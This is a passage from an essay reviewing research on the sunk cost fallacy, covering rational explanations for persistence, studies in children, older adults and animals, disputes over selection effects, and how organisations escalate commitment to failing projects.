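After six failures, the first man has more reason to carry on than when he began, and his neighbour has much less. Past effort would be irrelevant only if the chance of success never changed, which McAfee and colleagues call a rather special case. They think greater investment usually means success is nearer. That must be true of digging a tunnel of known length, but a project that has overrun its budget twice may be more like the radio. The model therefore justifies considering past spending, which is sometimes a reason to give up sooner.

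McAfee and colleagues add other reasons to persist. A large loss can be a sign that results vary widely, so a large gain is also possible. Someone who has spent most of her time or money on one project has less left to complete another. And a reputation for finishing things can attract partners. For example, two friends may be willing to leave their jobs and open a shop together only if neither expects the other to quit after a bad month. Someone who hates to waste what she has invested is a safer partner, even if she occasionally stays too long.

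These accounts predict that people care about how close they are to finishing, and Gwern lists several experiments in which this mattered more than the amount spent. The airline question mixed the two, since its plane was both expensive and 90 percent complete. Some of what psychologists call the sunk cost effect is probably a preference for finishing things, which is often sensible because the reward comes only when the work is finished.

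### Persistence as a way of learning

Felix Hoeffler (2008) suggested that persistence helps people learn faster, although they lose some value by persisting. Someone who drops every hobby at the first dull patch never finds out which ones she would have come to enjoy. If persistence serves this purpose, inexperienced people should persist more, and the tendency should fade when results are quick and clear.

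Gwern finds support for both predictions. In several experiments the effect weakened or disappeared once people could learn from their results. In others, people took longer to give up when information about profits was erratic. But a perfect reasoner would also need more data before giving up when the information is erratic, so the second result doesn't show that people honour sunk costs in order to learn.

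Studies of how age affects the sunk cost effect have had conflicting results. In 1999 Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued that young children honour sunk costs less than adults do, citing a study in which children imagined losing either a ticket for a merry-go-round or the money to buy one. Most of the older children would buy a ticket after losing the money but not after losing a ticket, as if a second ticket would cost them double. The five- and six-year-olds would usually buy one in either case.

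Other researchers have found the opposite or no trend. Baron and colleagues (1993) questioned 101 children aged 5 to 12, and about 30 percent honoured sunk costs, regardless of age. Klaczynski and Cottrell (2004) found that correct answers rose from 16 percent among the youngest children to 37 percent among adults. Two studies by Strough and colleagues found that people over 60 did better than students. More recently, *Young Children Do Not Anticipate That Sunk Costs Lead to Irrational Choices* used stories about someone who had collected two identical objects, one of them with difficulty. Adults expected past effort to affect which object the person kept, but children aged four to six did not.

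Hoeffler's theory fits the comparison of students with older people, but it doesn't easily explain why the tendency is absent in small children, who have the most to learn. Arkes and Ayton's own explanation is that people learn the rule "Don't waste" and apply it too widely, which would make the bias a by-product of a useful rule.

There is some evidence for this too. Arkes and Blumer described two identical frozen dinners to 89 students, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and said that one had to be thrown away. Twenty-one students said they would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one, though the price couldn't be a clue to quality. Zhu and Feldman repeated three of Arkes's later studies with 659 people, and their manuscript, *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, reports that two replicated.

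Ronayne and colleagues found that people who scored well on a test of overriding a tempting first answer were less likely to keep the worse lottery. We would expect this if the choice came from a rule that people apply without thinking.

### Whether other animals do it

Hoeffler was trying to explain why humans honour sunk costs and simpler animals don't, a contrast he took from Arkes and Ayton. Their best example is an experiment that Maestripieri and Alleva published in 1991. Eight days after mice gave birth, the researchers put a strange male near each litter and watched how fiercely the mother defended it. Some mothers had raised four pups from birth and some eight. Others had raised eight, but the researchers took four away a few hours before the test. In the last group, they removed four pups for ten minutes and then put them back.

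Mother mice with eight pups present fought harder than mothers with four, whether or not those four were all that remained of eight. How hard they fought depended on how many pups they still had to lose. If past investment had mattered, the mothers that had fed eight pups for eight days should have fought hardest, however many were left.

Later experiments have made the contrast with humans less clear. One found the effect in monkeys (*Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*). The review *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes another with pigeons. Half the time, ten pecks at a key brought food, and otherwise it took 40, 80 or 160. A pigeon could start again at any point by pecking another key. After ten pecks without food, it needed at least 30 more, but if it always started again at that point, it would get food every 20 pecks on average. The review lists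 the pigeons' persistence among several demonstrations of the fallacy in animals. Gwern isn't convinced, because the set-up is complicated and a pigeon may not notice that it has passed ten pecks.

The largest dispute is about a 2018 study by Brian Sweis and colleagues. Mice and rats ran between four feeding stations, and people clicked between four galleries of short videos. At each stop a signal showed how long the wait would be, up to 30 seconds, and the animals and people could leave before it ended. With the same time left to wait, all three species were more likely to stay if they had already waited longer.

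Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, explain this pattern without sunk costs. They imagine an economist queueing for coffee whose desire for it varies. In an example with invented numbers, she has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any five minutes on half of all mornings, and a 50 percent chance on the other half. When she joins the queue, her average chance of staying another five minutes is 70 percent. Among the mornings when she has waited 15 minutes, it is 84 percent. She never considers the time she has spent. The average rises because, on most of the mornings when she didn't much want coffee, she has already left.

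Redish, Abram and colleagues replied in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022) that this can't be the whole explanation. They changed Ott and colleagues' simulation so that the simulated animals accepted every offer, and the pattern remained. But the animals could still drop out while waiting, so the change removed only part of the selection. Redish and colleagues also found that the simulation fitted the records of individual mice and rats poorly.

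Redish and colleagues also report that the effect appears mainly when an animal has accepted a wait it would normally refuse. This might mean that the animal is slow to correct a mistake, but their analysis shows the same pattern in the simulation. A cleaner experiment would lock each animal in for a random time, without showing it the total wait, and always open the gate when ten seconds of the wait remain. No animal could leave before then, so any remaining difference would come from the waiting.

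The newest experiments on people may have the same weakness. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) had 36 students and then 89 people online solve arithmetic problems for a chance of a $1 reward. People were more willing to solve a problem if they had already solved one for the same project than if the project was new, even when difficulty and the chance of success were equal. But a project reached its second problem only if the person had agreed to the first, so the data on second problems would often have left out moments when the person was tired or bored.

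### Who gains and who pays

There is little evidence that honouring sunk costs does individuals much harm. The study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues linked better decision-making to fewer bad experiences, but resistance to sunk costs by itself was only weakly related to having fewer of them. Gwern also cites two African studies of insecticide-treated bed nets, in which households that paid for a net used it no more than households that got one free. In one of them, the same households did honour sunk costs when answering hypothetical questions.

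The bias may even help someone who gives up too easily. Suppose a novelist takes 12 months to write a book worth 120 points to her, or 10 points a month. After three months, finishing the book is worth 120 points for nine more months' work, or about 13 a month. But if she overrates every new idea by half, a new book looks worth 15 a month, so she switches. If she has a new idea every three months, she will never finish anything. Reluctance to waste three months' work would offset her excitement.

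In organisations, the people who decide to continue a project often don't bear the cost. Biologists call the sunk cost fallacy the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together. Concorde barely covered its running costs and never repaid its development. But according to an account that Gwern quotes, the British government privately thought it a "commercial disaster", and political and legal obstacles kept both governments from withdrawing. If so, ministers could have understood sunk costs and still carried on.

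People who want the money spent can also use others' dislike of waste. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said in 1981 that the trick was to start building plants before opponents noticed. He expected nobody to stop the work once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground.

In a 1991 experiment by Glen Whyte, people were less inclined to keep funding a failing project when a group had made the original decision than when they were personally responsible for it. The experiment is cited in support of Gwern's suggestion that organisations persist with failing projects partly because they spread responsibility among many people, but it found the reverse. A stronger reason may be that whoever admits a failure gets the blame.

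*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that a change of senior managers predicted how much a bank set aside for bad loans. New managers may find it easier to admit their predecessors' mistakes, though banks in trouble are also more likely to replace their managers.

One bank tried to use this idea. When a loan officer reported that a borrower had become riskier, the bank might watch the loan more closely or give it to someone else. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that both measures seemed to curb further lending to failing borrowers. But officers threatened with either one became more likely to keep rating borrowers as safer than they were, and increased their lending to these borrowers by over 30 percent on average. Gwern judges that the policy still helped overall. It would probably have helped more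 if someone else had rechecked a random sample of the loans that officers called safe.

### A verdict for each kind of case

When people know the future returns and nothing else depends on continuing, honouring a sunk cost is an error they can safely correct. The worse lottery and the £2,500 boat are examples. Economics lectures are unlikely to help, judging by Arkes and Blumer's students. Experiments that Gwern cites suggest that it helps to spell out the cost of continuing, or to set a budget before starting.

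The woman with the concert ticket should give the price some weight if she is tired and can't remember why she bought it, but none if she remembers her reasons and they no longer hold.

The owner of a project of unknown length should ask whether it is more like the ring or the radio. If each failure makes success less likely, the money already spent is a reason to stop.

The case for leaving the bias alone rests more on argument than on experiments. It is strongest for someone who is learning a skill or seldom finishes anything. She can limit the risk by choosing in advance a date to reconsider, such as the end of a term of violin lessons, and not reconsidering before then.

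If other people are relying on her to continue, she should consider how breaking her promise would affect them and her reputation. That may justify accepting a small loss to finish a shared project, but not an unlimited one. She can also ask her partners whether they want to stop too.

Organisations have good reason to counteract persistence, because it often serves the person who would be blamed for stopping a project. Someone who didn't start the project should decide whether it continues, after reading the original reasons for it. The organisation should also check some projects that nobody has reported as failing.
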